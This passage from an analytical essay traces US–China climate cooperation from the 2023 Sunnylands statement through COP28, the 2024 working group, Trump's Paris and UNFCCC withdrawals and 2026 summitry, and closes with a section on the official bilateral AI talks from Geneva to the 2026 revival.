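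This was more a forecast than a commitment, because the envoys set no figure for a "meaningful" reduction. If, hypothetically, Chinese power stations emitted 5 billion tons at their peak and 4.9 billion in 2030, Beijing could call that 2 percent cut meaningful. China was also installing renewables rapidly before the envoys met at Sunnylands. It added 78 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2023, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023), which brought the total to 470 gigawatts. That was an increase of about a fifth in six months.

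### What the statement left out

China did not commit to ending its use of coal, to stopping approvals of new coal plants or to an earlier date for its coal use to start falling. The statement mentioned coal only alongside oil and gas, as something that renewables would replace. Chinese authorities were then approving a surge of new coal plants to guard against power shortages. The envoys also left out the long-term future of fossil fuels, which was going to be the main dispute at COP28, the UN conference due to open in Dubai two weeks later. Reuters reporters Stanway and Volcovici (2023) noted that the two countries still differed on phasing out fossil fuels.

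Neither government changed its 2030 target. Li contrasted the statement with those of the Obama years and found no "groundbreaking domestic commitment" from either side. He attributed this to domestic politics in both countries and their poor relations. The contrast is smaller than he suggested, because the 2014 targets also repeated existing plans, but in 2014 the presidents published numbers that other governments did not yet have.

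In remarks quoted by the Sunnylands estate, which hosted the talks, Kerry later said China had agreed there to "accelerate the reduction of emissions in this decade". The statement supports this only for power stations, and even there it describes reductions as an expected result rather than a commitment.

### Did Sunnylands shape the Dubai agreement?

COP28 had to complete the first global stocktake, a review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years to guide each country's next target. Nearly 200 governments adopted it on December 13. The table compares the main terms, with the Dubai wording taken from Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023).

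| | Sunnylands, November 14 | COP28, December 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **2035 targets** | Both countries' targets to be economy-wide and cover all greenhouse gases | "Encourages" all countries to do the same |
| **Renewables** | Support for tripling world capacity by 2030 | Calls for tripling world capacity by 2030 |
| **Fossil fuels** | Renewables to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas in power generation | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels", with net-zero emissions by 2050 |
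| **Coal power** | No separate commitment | A phase-down of "unabated" coal power, repeated from Glasgow |
| **Methane** | National "actions/targets" for 2035 | Substantial cuts by 2030, without a figure |
| **Carbon capture** | At least five projects in each country by 2030 | Faster deployment, particularly where emissions are hard to cut |

The closest match is on the 2035 targets. Kerry and Xie had written that the stocktake "should encourage" economy-wide targets covering all greenhouse gases, and the conference used the same verb and nearly the same words. Many developing countries' targets had covered only carbon dioxide or only parts of their economies. The bilateral text probably did shape the global one here, because these countries could more easily have refused to widen their targets if China, the largest developing country, had refused too.

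The match on renewables is weaker evidence, because both texts drew on the earlier G20 declaration. China also did not join a voluntary pledge at Dubai to triple renewables and double the rate of energy-efficiency gains. Li (2023), in *Three Observations on China at COP28*, explained that Beijing distrusts side declarations, doubted that it could meet the efficiency goal and objected to wording on coal that was reportedly added at the last minute. China did not block the same two goals when they appeared in the stocktake. Li thought Beijing was more comfortable not opposing a text than supporting it.

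The call to "transition away" from fossil fuels came from outside the US–China talks. The week Kerry and Xie were negotiating in California, leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum, which includes Australia, committed to a "transition away from coal, oil and gas in our energy systems" (communiqué quoted in Investor Group on Climate Change, *Statement on Pacific Islands Forum Commitment on Coal, Oil & Gas Phase-Out*, 2023). In Dubai more than 100 countries wanted a "phase-out", and Saudi Arabia led the resistance. On December 11 the conference's Emirati president, Sultan Al Jaber, circulated a draft saying only that countries "could" reduce fossil fuels, and most delegations, including Kerry's, condemned it. *How COP's fossil fuel taboo was finally broken by the Emiratis* (Legendre and Couronne, 2023) recounts how Australia and Norway then brought back the word "transition".

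Kerry said foreign ministers had told him "again and again" that there would have been no consensus in Dubai without the common ground that the United States and China had found, particularly at Sunnylands. Xie said the two delegations had offered joint proposals that broke the deadlock, according to the China Daily report *China, US help break COP28 deadlock* (Xu, 2023). He did not describe the proposals in that report, so his claim is hard to check, and both men had an interest in taking credit.

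Other negotiators do support part of it. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so China at least had to not object to the agreement. China and India belonged to a group of developing countries that opposed a phase-out, partly arguing that the stocktake had no mandate to set goals for particular sectors. A European negotiator told Legendre and Couronne that the key American contribution was securing China's backing. China also had good relations with several oil exporters, and some observers told S&P Global that it had helped those exporters and the developed countries understand each other.

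The partnership had drawbacks. Legendre and Couronne report that Washington let other countries lead the fight for a phase-out because it did not want to upset China, and the European negotiator found the American delegation unenthusiastic at first. The final text also left out an earlier draft's wording on ending permits for new coal plants, another subject missing from the Sunnylands statement. Li concluded that early peaking and less reliance on coal were still issues that China "guards against".

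A deal between the two countries also had less influence on other governments than in 2014. Back then, China could bring much of the developing world with it because their positions were similar. By 2023 China's economy had slowed, and its emissions were close to their peak and looked far less like India's. Li thought the Sunnylands terms might seem a low bar to Americans but not to much of the global south. Even if the envoys had agreed on more, the statement's influence in Dubai would have been limited. The statement seems to have shaped the passage on national targets, while the talks around it made it easier for China to accept words on fossil fuels that others had written.

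### The working group in 2024

The working group held its kick-off meeting in January 2024. Right afterward, on January 12, China announced that Xie would step down and be replaced by Liu Zhenmin, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. John Podesta, who had worked on the 2014 deal in the Obama White House, took over from Kerry as the American negotiator. The talks thus lost the friendship between Kerry and Xie, which many people had credited for their survival. Liu and Podesta first met in person at the group's meeting in Washington on May 8–9, according to Trivium China's *Chinese, US climate envoys find hope in a hopeless place* (2024).

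The official account of that meeting, in Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*, repeats a good deal that the two countries had already said. They recalled China's intention, announced three years earlier, to phase down coal consumption in its next five-year plan (2026 to 2030), and the American intention to get all electricity from clean sources by 2035. They also welcomed the call made in Dubai for 2035 targets covering all greenhouse gases, and scheduled a conference of American states and Chinese provinces for the end of May in Berkeley, California.

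Methane received the most practical attention. The two sides agreed to cooperate on building the skills to use methane-reducing technologies and on improving the systems each country uses to measure its emissions. China needed better measurement before it could set a credible target. The governments also planned to host a methane summit at COP29 in Baku that November, after one at COP28 the year before.

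It is less certain that the United States could teach China much about coal mines, China's largest source of methane. Chinese mines release more than half of the world's coal-mine methane, Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund told S&P Global, whereas much of the international effort concerned oil and gas. Kevin Mo, who runs a Chinese climate institute, said Europe and the United States had very few proven technologies for coal mines to share. If he was right, even frequent meetings between officials might have done little to cut these emissions.

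The group met again in Beijing on September 4–6. By then, four sub-groups had been exchanging information on energy, methane, the circular economy and action by provinces and cities, according to an American statement distributed by Public (2024), a press-release service. Podesta also met Wang Yi and called the talks "excellent" while acknowledging "some differences", according to Zawya. China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* suggested that a roundtable of local governments held during the visit could be a safeguard if Trump won the election that November, because California and the Chinese provinces could keep talking even if Washington stopped.

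US and Chinese officials met more consistently in 2024 than in any year since the Obama administration. The working group met on schedule in both capitals and continued through a change of envoys. But it set no new target for either country and mostly produced plans for further exchanges.

### Tariffs on the remedy

In May 2024, the same month the working group met in Washington, the Biden administration raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars and solar cells. Tariffs on Chinese solar panels had already caused friction when Kerry visited Beijing. In January, S&P Global had reported fears that American tariffs on Chinese electric cars and batteries would strain relations after Kerry and Xie left their posts.

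These tariffs differed from the 2021 customs order on solar materials from Xinjiang. Washington had cited forced labour to justify that order, and a company could in principle comply by finding another supplier. The 2024 tariffs applied to goods because they were Chinese, and both countries needed those goods to cut emissions.

In the earlier example of countries A and B, a cut in emissions costs the country that makes it 10 and benefits it by only 6. Suppose B's factories now make solar cells so cheaply that a cut costs either country 5. Each country then gains 1 by cutting, whatever the other does. Cheap technology can thus remove the free-rider problem without a treaty, even where years of negotiation have failed. But if a trade dispute leads A to shut out B's cells with a tariff and build with more expensive ones of its own, a cut costs A 8. Cutting then leaves A worse off by 2, and the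 free-rider problem returns.

There is also a climate argument for the tariffs. If Chinese imports closed car factories, American voters in those towns might turn against electric cars, and the government might lose the support it needs to keep its climate laws. Manufacturers who expect to profit from clean energy lobby for policies that support it. A country that buys nearly all its solar cells from a rival also has reason to worry that a crisis could interrupt its supply. A tariff that builds up a domestic industry could therefore lead to more emissions cuts over twenty years, even though it makes cuts more expensive in the first five. That depends on the new factories becoming competitive, which protected industries often fail to do.

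The tariffs show how little climate envoys control, and so how hard it is for them to separate climate from rivalry. Podesta and Liu could discuss methane without settling who would sell electric cars to whom, but they could not discuss how quickly Americans would give up petrol without running into trade policy. The working group mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on subjects with little commercial rivalry, such as leaking mines, recycling and forests. This helped keep the channel open, but it left the largest economic decisions of the energy transition out of the talks.

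### Separation, or a deliverable for the summit

The argument that Sunnylands kept climate cooperation separate from rivalry rests mainly on events in 2024. Washington raised tariffs on the products in which Chinese industry had invested most heavily, and Beijing still hosted the working group four months later. Chinese officials had stronger grounds for complaint than they had in 2021 over American solar sanctions, but they did not stop the talks. The 2023 statement was also more than ceremonial. China gave up some useful ambiguity by promising to count every greenhouse gas, and neither government's public account mentions an American concession in return.

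The first evidence for the other reading is the timing. Blinken went to Beijing in June 2023 and Kerry in July. The governments released the climate text on the eve of a summit meant to steady relations, where the presidents welcomed it. Li described the statement as part of the same agenda, and many Chinese experts had seen Kerry's July visit as part of a diplomatic reset, according to the Press Herald. After Dubai, Xie said that climate work had "to some extent" helped the wider relationship, which is the old argument for climate as a pillar. If Beijing valued the statement as a contribution to better relations, it had reason to produce or withhold such statements depending on whether it wanted relations to improve.

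The second reading explains 2023 better. From August 2022 onward, climate talks had tracked the wider relationship. They stopped after Pelosi's visit, slowed after the balloon and recovered once senior officials were travelling again. A separate channel should have recovered on its own timetable, and the working group, which both governments had wanted since Glasgow, should not have had to wait for relations to improve. The text can still be useful even if the occasion was political, because a summit gives negotiators a deadline and presidents a reason to approve compromises, as the APEC meeting did in 2014.

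The response to the tariffs is real but limited evidence that climate cooperation can be separated from rivalry. Like the hacking indictment of 2014, the tariffs were a dispute that Beijing could answer in the same field without touching climate, and they came while both governments were trying to keep relations calm. Beijing did not have to choose between the climate talks and something it valued as highly as its claim to Taiwan. The two governments had shown that they could protect climate cooperation from a trade dispute during a thaw. This was more than Wang Yi's desert image suggested, but much less than Kerry had asked for.

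## 2025 and 2026: relations improve and climate cooperation lapses

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, and announced the same day that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement again. His first withdrawal had taken more than three years, but this one took only a year. The United States gave notice on January 27, 2025, and its membership ended on January 27, 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025).

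Trump did not replace John Podesta, Biden's last climate negotiator. The Sunnylands statement had put the two countries' envoys in charge of the working group, so the group lost its American head. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also closed the State Department's climate office and dismissed staff who worked on international negotiations, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). There is no record of the working group meeting after Biden left office.

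Shortly before the 2024 election, Wang and Bland argued in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* that working groups and similar structures help cooperation survive political tension. There was some evidence for this, since the group planned at Glasgow eventually started after China's suspension. But both governments had wanted it to start, and a working group offers much less protection when a president rejects its subject.

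On January 7, 2026, Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC and many other international bodies. In a fact sheet that day, the White House accused many of them of promoting "radical climate policies", according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The UN received the notice on February 27, and the withdrawal takes effect one year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The United States was therefore still legally a member of the convention in December 2026, although it had sent no delegation to that year's conference or the one before.

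Leaving the convention will make it harder for the United States to return to the Paris Agreement. Biden applied to rejoin the agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again on February 19, 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. But Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that only members of the convention can belong to the agreement, and that a country that leaves the convention counts as having left both. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

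Besides staying away, the administration threatened tariffs on countries that supported a carbon tax on shipping, according to Newsmax. This reversed the usual purpose of issue linkage, since Scott Barrett had proposed trade sanctions to make countries cut their emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency also withheld American emissions data from the UN for the first time, whereas Obama had pressed China at Copenhagen in 2009 to open its emissions reports to international review.

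### What American states could continue

California has dealt with China directly for years. It signed a cooperation agreement with China's National Development and Reform Commission in 2013, and Governor Gavin Newsom agreed to further cooperation when he met Xi in 2023, according to Wang and Bland. These agreements did not depend on a federal envoy or on American membership of the Paris Agreement, so they could continue without either.

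State governments were also visible at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* reports that a coalition of mostly Democratic governors, mayors and members of Congress brought about 120 delegates, more than many national governments did. Cities and states that make up over 60 percent of the American economy promised to continue their climate policies.

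This is better evidence that American climate policy has survived than that cooperation with China has. In Antalya, Newsom spoke of China mainly as a competitor that was "cleaning our clock" in new technology and supply chains, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blasts Trump’s climate retreat as giving China an edge* (2026). California and a Chinese province can still compare ways of measuring methane or running a carbon market, but they cannot set a national emissions target, lift a tariff on solar cells or vote at UN conferences.

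### A thaw without climate

Relations first became much worse. In the spring of 2025, each government raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 percent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. Relations began to recover on October 30, when Trump and Xi met in person for the first time since 2019, in Busan, South Korea.

China promised to remove its mineral export controls and stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients to the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Trump reduced his fentanyl-related tariffs to 10 percent. A Chinese spokeswoman said the presidents had agreed to cooperate more on trade, energy and other matters, according to TAG24's *China issues official response to Trump's meeting with Xi*.

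The presidents met three more times by the end of November 2026. Trump went to Beijing in May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Xi made a state visit to Washington in September, and Trump returned to China in November for the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They set up boards to manage trade and investment, agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and arranged official talks on AI. Serious disputes remained, particularly over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Still, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, something he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power.

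The published accounts of the 2026 meetings contain no promise on climate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers the May visit, lists aircraft, beef and poultry but no climate commitment. China's list of September outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo but nothing on emissions. Climate is also missing from the American list of September outcomes, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and from the account of the November meeting in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Washington had not published its own account of the November meeting when the first reports appeared.

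In that November account, Xi said that cooperation on narcotics, online fraud and the repatriation of illegal immigrants had "yielded positive results". China had suspended its cooperation with the United States on narcotics, repatriation and transnational crime in August 2022, on the same day it suspended the climate talks.

| Halted by China in August 2022 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Counternarcotics** | Joint investigations and arrests |
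| **Repatriation of illegal immigrants** | Cooperation that Xi praised and offered to deepen |
| **Work against transnational crime** | Cooperation on telephone and online fraud |
| **Military contacts** | Plans for a memorandum on crisis communication |
| **Climate talks** | No mention in the published accounts |

China did not single out climate in this table. It resumed formal climate talks in November 2022, only 101 days after suspending them, and continued them until the US government lost interest. The suspended work resumed where both governments wanted to cooperate, and in 2026 Trump wanted Chinese help with fentanyl and deportations but not with emissions.

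An official account lists what a government wants known, so the omission of climate does not prove that nobody mentioned it. But Beijing often includes its own demands in such accounts even when Washington has not accepted them. In Xinhua's November report, Xi tells Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Xi could easily have added a sentence about climate and apparently chose not to.

The earlier bargaining example suggests why Beijing had little reason to press for climate talks. Trump, unlike Kerry, would concede nothing to get them. China now had more leverage in talks on narcotics, where Washington still had something to lose.

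The two governments did make agreements about fossil fuels. In September China promised to import at least 10 million tons of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). That is about a quarter of one percent of the coal China burns annually, and it may replace coal from elsewhere, so the effect on emissions should be small.

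A larger agreement followed in Shenzhen on November 19, the day before COP31 was due to close. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced that they would increase the production and supply of petroleum products because the war in Iran had disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister in charge of negotiations at COP31, defended China's role in Antalya when asked about the announcement. He said China was participating "very actively", according to ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China pese a acuerdo* (2026).

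COP31 in Antalya ended on November 22 without an agreement. European countries and small vulnerable states had rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*. American absence may have made the failure more likely, since in Dubai American negotiators had helped get China to accept language on fossil fuels. But nearly 200 governments had agreed on a text in Brazil in 2025 without the United States, and the dispute with oil exporters would have been difficult in any case.

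### Good relations are not enough

Wang Yi's oasis remark implied that climate cooperation could not survive in a bad relationship. The events of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that claim, but they show that cooperation does not necessarily return when relations improve. Trump abandoned climate policy before the tariff war and did not reverse that decision during it or after he and Xi became friendly again. Large changes in the relationship in both directions had no visible effect on the climate talks.

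It also weakens Todd Stern's argument for climate cooperation as a pillar of the relationship. By 2026 the two countries were cooperating on several other subjects, including soybeans and fentanyl, and relations had improved without climate cooperation. Any subject on which both presidents want to cooperate seems able to support the relationship. Climate officials who defend their talks mainly by pointing to diplomatic benefits may therefore find the talks easy to replace.

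Better relations could still help a future administration that wanted to resume climate cooperation. NDTV's *At COP30 Summit, China Says US Will "Some Day" Return* reports that Li Gao, who led China's delegation at the 2025 UN conference, said he believed the United States would come back "some day". Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but Congress cannot appoint an envoy or hold talks with Beijing. Unless Trump changes his mind, the lapse will probably last until a new president takes office in January 2029.

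American negotiators would then struggle to be believed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, told an audience in Antalya that after Trump's first term Americans had told their partners it was "an aberration", according to Reuters. That explanation will be harder to believe a second time. China might still agree to meetings, which require little of it, but hesitate to make a promise that depended on what the United States would do over ten years.

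### Counting the months

Counting months shows which government kept the bilateral channel closed for longer. The count covers almost 164 months, from April 13, 2013, when the two governments set up their first climate working group, to December 1, 2026. In this count, the two lapses start with Trump's inaugurations on January 20, 2017 and January 20, 2025, and the first ends with Biden's on January 20, 2021. The suspension starts with China's announcement on August 5, 2022, and ends either on November 14, 2022, when Biden and Xi met in Bali, or on July 16, 2023, when Kerry arrived in Beijing.

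| | Suspension ends at Bali | Suspension ends with Kerry's visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 90 months (55%) | 82 months (50%) |
| **Suspended by China** | 3 months (2%) | 11 months (7%) |
| **Lapsed by US choice** | 70 months (43%) | 70 months (43%) |

American elections closed the channel for at least six times as long as the dispute over Taiwan did. Choosing other reasonable dates changes this result little. For example, starting the first lapse in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, would reclassify only about four months from "lapsed" to "open".

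The figures for open months overstate how much the channel was used, because they count any month in which both governments were willing to use it. They include the nine months after Glasgow, when the new working group never met. If the suspension ended at Bali, they also include the slow spring of 2023 after the balloon incident.

The share of months in which talks were suspended also depends on which months are counted. China could not punish the United States by suspending talks that Washington had already abandoned. Both governments wanted climate talks for about 93 months, and China suspended them for 4 percent of that time if the suspension ended at Bali, or 12 percent if it ended with Kerry's visit. Those shares are fairly low, but few of the 93 months contained a crisis as serious as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. That visit came closest to a hard test, and the talks stopped within three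 days.

### What happened to emissions

In the 2014 announcement, the United States set a target of cutting its emissions to 26–28 percent below the 2005 level by 2025. It appears to have missed that target. The best recent figures come from private researchers, because the American government no longer reports its emissions to the UN. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that emissions rose by about 2.4 percent in 2025, which left them about 18 percent below the 2005 level.

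A UN report in October 2026 called the United States the "major exception" to a slowdown in emissions among the G20 economies in 2025. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, attributes this to a cold winter and electricity demand from new data centers. Much of the shortfall in US emissions cuts predates Trump's second term, since Rhodium estimated that emissions in 2024 were only about 20 percent below the 2005 level.

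China has done better against its own 2014 targets, which were easier in some respects.

| Target announced in 2014 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| **United States: emissions 26–28% below 2005 in 2025** | Missed, at about 18% |
| **China: around 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030** | Just under 20% in 2024, and above it in 2025 |
| **China: carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030** | Possibly reached, with emissions roughly level since early 2024 |

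Renewables' share of China's energy is much lower than their share of its generating capacity, which Chinese officials prefer to quote. Renewables made up 60.7 percent of capacity, or 2,455 gigawatts, in mid-2026, according to *China to send delegation to COP31*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Capacity is the most that power stations could generate at one moment. Solar farms produce nothing at night, so they supply less electricity over a year than coal plants of the same capacity can. Much of China's energy also goes into furnaces, boilers and engines that do not use electricity.

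Even so, capacity grew very quickly. In 2014, when China had fewer than 500 gigawatts of renewables, the White House estimated that it would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity by 2030 to meet its energy target. China has since added roughly twice the upper estimate, four years early and without counting nuclear plants.

It is less certain whether China's carbon dioxide emissions have peaked. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, found that emissions had been flat or falling since early 2024 and fell by about 0.3 percent in 2025. A change that small is within the likely error of China's energy statistics. A peak can be identified only in hindsight, as premature claims about 2014 showed, and several more years of decline would be much better evidence. Slow growth in construction has reduced demand for steel and cement, but the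 government could reverse some of that if it wanted faster growth.

Xi announced at a UN meeting in September 2025 that by 2035 China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10 percent below their peak and raise the non-fossil share of its energy above 30 percent. The emissions target covers the whole economy and every greenhouse gas, as Kerry and Xie had agreed at Sunnylands for both countries' targets.

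Xi did not say how high the peak would be, which leaves the same kind of gap as in 2014. If Chinese emissions peak at 15 billion tons, a 10 percent cut would leave 13.5 billion. If they peak at 16 billion, the same cut would leave 14.4 billion, and China would meet its target either way. China therefore has an incentive under the target to cut emissions after the peak, but not to keep the peak low.

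The United States had submitted its own 2035 target in December 2024, a cut of 61–66 percent from the 2005 level. Both countries' targets met the terms of the Sunnylands statement, but only China's remained in place, because Trump had abandoned the US target in January 2025.

### How much did the talks cause?

Most of China's progress on clean power probably had little to do with the talks. Its solar capacity first exceeded its coal-fired capacity at the end of July 2026, eighteen months after the United States stopped taking part. Developers can build a solar farm in a year or less, much faster than a coal or nuclear plant. If Chinese officials had been approving solar farms to satisfy American negotiators, they would have lost that incentive well before 2026.

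The low cost of solar power is a simpler explanation. As in the earlier example of B's factories, cheap cells make more and more emissions cuts worthwhile even without a bargain. Developers build solar farms to sell electricity, and provinces support them because solar factories employ people.

Industrial policy helped make the cells cheap. Chinese governments supported solar, battery and car makers for many years, and the resulting competition pushed down prices at home and abroad. According to official figures, by 2026 China had led the world in making and selling electric and hybrid cars for eleven years in a row. Beijing wanted these industries for growth and exports, and it still wanted them for those reasons after the climate envoys stopped meeting. The Paris Agreement may have helped by giving manufacturers more confidence that other countries would buy their products, so the talks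 could have had some influence through the market, though nobody has measured it.

Energy security, meaning supplies that an enemy or a distant war cannot interrupt, also gives China a reason to use less oil. China imports most of its oil, some of it through the Strait of Hormuz, and cars that run on Chinese electricity reduce that dependence. But the same concern has increased the use of fossil fuels. China has plenty of coal, and fear of power shortages led it to approve many new coal plants from 2022 onward. The Shenzhen statement on petroleum likewise called for more production in response to a shortage. Energy security therefore explains China's shift to electric cars better than it explains a possible fall in emissions.

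The talks seem to have influenced which gases China's 2035 target covers more than how much China intends to cut. China kept its Sunnylands promise to include methane and the other gases it had previously left out, even after its American partners had gone. This is close to the evidence one would want of the talks' influence, because China had resisted the policy before the joint commitment and adopted it soon after. Cheap technology is a poorer explanation here, since capturing gas from old coal mines rarely pays for itself. Other pressure may have contributed, as the Dubai conference had encouraged every country to include these gases and European governments had been asking China to do so.

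In the United States, the talks may have helped Obama and Biden defend their climate policies, but the Inflation Reduction Act passed while China had suspended the talks, and its support came from domestic interests. The 2014 announcement could not prevent a later president from dropping its target or data centers from using more electricity.

If the talks had a large effect on the climate, it was probably through the Paris Agreement, which they helped make possible. Before Paris, projections of warming this century exceeded 4 degrees Celsius. The COP31 draft put the figure at just over 2.5 degrees if countries carried out their current plans, according to CBS News. That drop of about a degree and a half assumes that governments keep their promises, and it reflects every change since Paris, including cheaper batteries and slower growth in China. The agreement accounts for only part of the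 drop, and the bilateral talks account for only part of the agreement's effect. Even a few hundredths of a degree would justify the diplomats' salaries, but there is no way to tell from the record whether the talks had that large an effect.

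## 2023 to December 2026: the official talks on AI

On November 15, 2023, the day after Kerry and Xie's Sunnylands statement came out, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed to open official talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a hotline between the two capitals for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Over the next three years, officials held at least two rounds of talks, more than two years apart.

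### Geneva

The first round of talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Both delegations included officials from several agencies, but the choice of leaders suggests that Washington expected a technical discussion and Beijing a diplomatic one.

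Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese treated runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer control, as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls, which had barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The only participant the newspaper names is an American, so the account may lean towards Washington's view of the talks.

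The meeting produced no tangible result. Both governments published accounts of it, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete cooperation in them and described the meeting as "setting up the table".

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons for the Chinese response. He said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", and he thought they found runaway AI rather abstract. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, while Chinese companies focused on using AI in factories, robots and other products. A government with that strategy might sincerely see loss of control as a danger that Americans were creating.

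Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and went to Geneva, doubted that China was so uninterested. He said Chinese laboratories had fallen behind because they lacked computing power, and their leaders admitted it. If he is right, Chinese officials had good reason to play down the danger and talk about the chips they needed.

AI safety and export controls are connected, whatever motive Chinese officials had for linking them. Advanced chips determine how powerful a system a company can train, so export controls on chips limit Chinese AI. Solar panels had caused similar trouble for Kerry and Xie, but solar power was one item on a long climate agenda, and the two envoys could work on methane instead. Chips, by contrast, affect nearly everything that an AI dialogue might discuss.

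### Why the nuclear statement succeeded

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time before Biden left office. They affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times calls this an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader than what the presidents said. Command systems also include the radars and computers that warn of an attack, and an AI program could sort their data while a person still decided whether to launch. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

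The statement probably succeeded because it required so little of either president. Few leaders want to give a machine the most dangerous decision they control. Suppose that keeping a person in charge slows a country's response to an attack, a loss of 1, but makes a catastrophic mistake less likely, which is worth 3 to that country and 3 to its rival. The country then has a net gain of 2 whatever the rival does, so the free-rider problem does not arise.

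The presidents also avoided the subject that had divided their officials in Geneva. Their statement applied equally to both countries, did not slow any Chinese company and left the export controls unchanged. It required little trust because neither government had to admit inspectors. Like the climate targets of 2014, the statement mostly recorded what both sides already intended to do.

Even so, it is useful evidence about linkage. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi was willing to make a joint statement on nuclear weapons and AI, although the dispute over Taiwan continued. Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal", meaning that it showed the two countries could cooperate on AI.

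aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing it. They may have helped, but the delegates there had not even agreed on what to discuss. The presidents' need for something to announce at their last summit seems at least as important.

### The lapse and the alarm over Mythos

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He found their view of AI "far more laissez-faire", and they did not seem particularly interested. The AI talks lapsed in January 2025, the same month as the climate talks, without either government naming a grievance or declaring a halt.

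aisafetychina describes the gap as a two-year freeze, but Biden was still president for the first eight months of it. Both governments wanted an AI dialogue then and still held no second round. The channel was already idle when Trump took office, much as the climate working group had been idle between Glasgow and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Some prominent Chinese experts asked for talks while the US government was uninterested. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. The next month in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Their remarks suggest that at least part of China's policy community no longer saw such risks as merely theoretical, though neither expert spoke for the government.

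American interest returned in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". According to American officials, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

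The visit came at a difficult moment for AI diplomacy. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Distilling a model means training a cheaper system on its answers. Just before the summit, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Many of them saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

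Trump and Xi agreed to the talks anyway. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminals. This was a much easier aim than preventing runaway AI, because neither government had to restrain its own companies' research. China's announcement of May 19, published by Xinhua, said only that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, without mentioning non-state actors or any other particular risk.

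So the lapse ended without an election. The president who had let the dialogue drop changed his mind about AI after a new and frightening example of its danger, whereas no flood or heatwave has changed his view of climate change.

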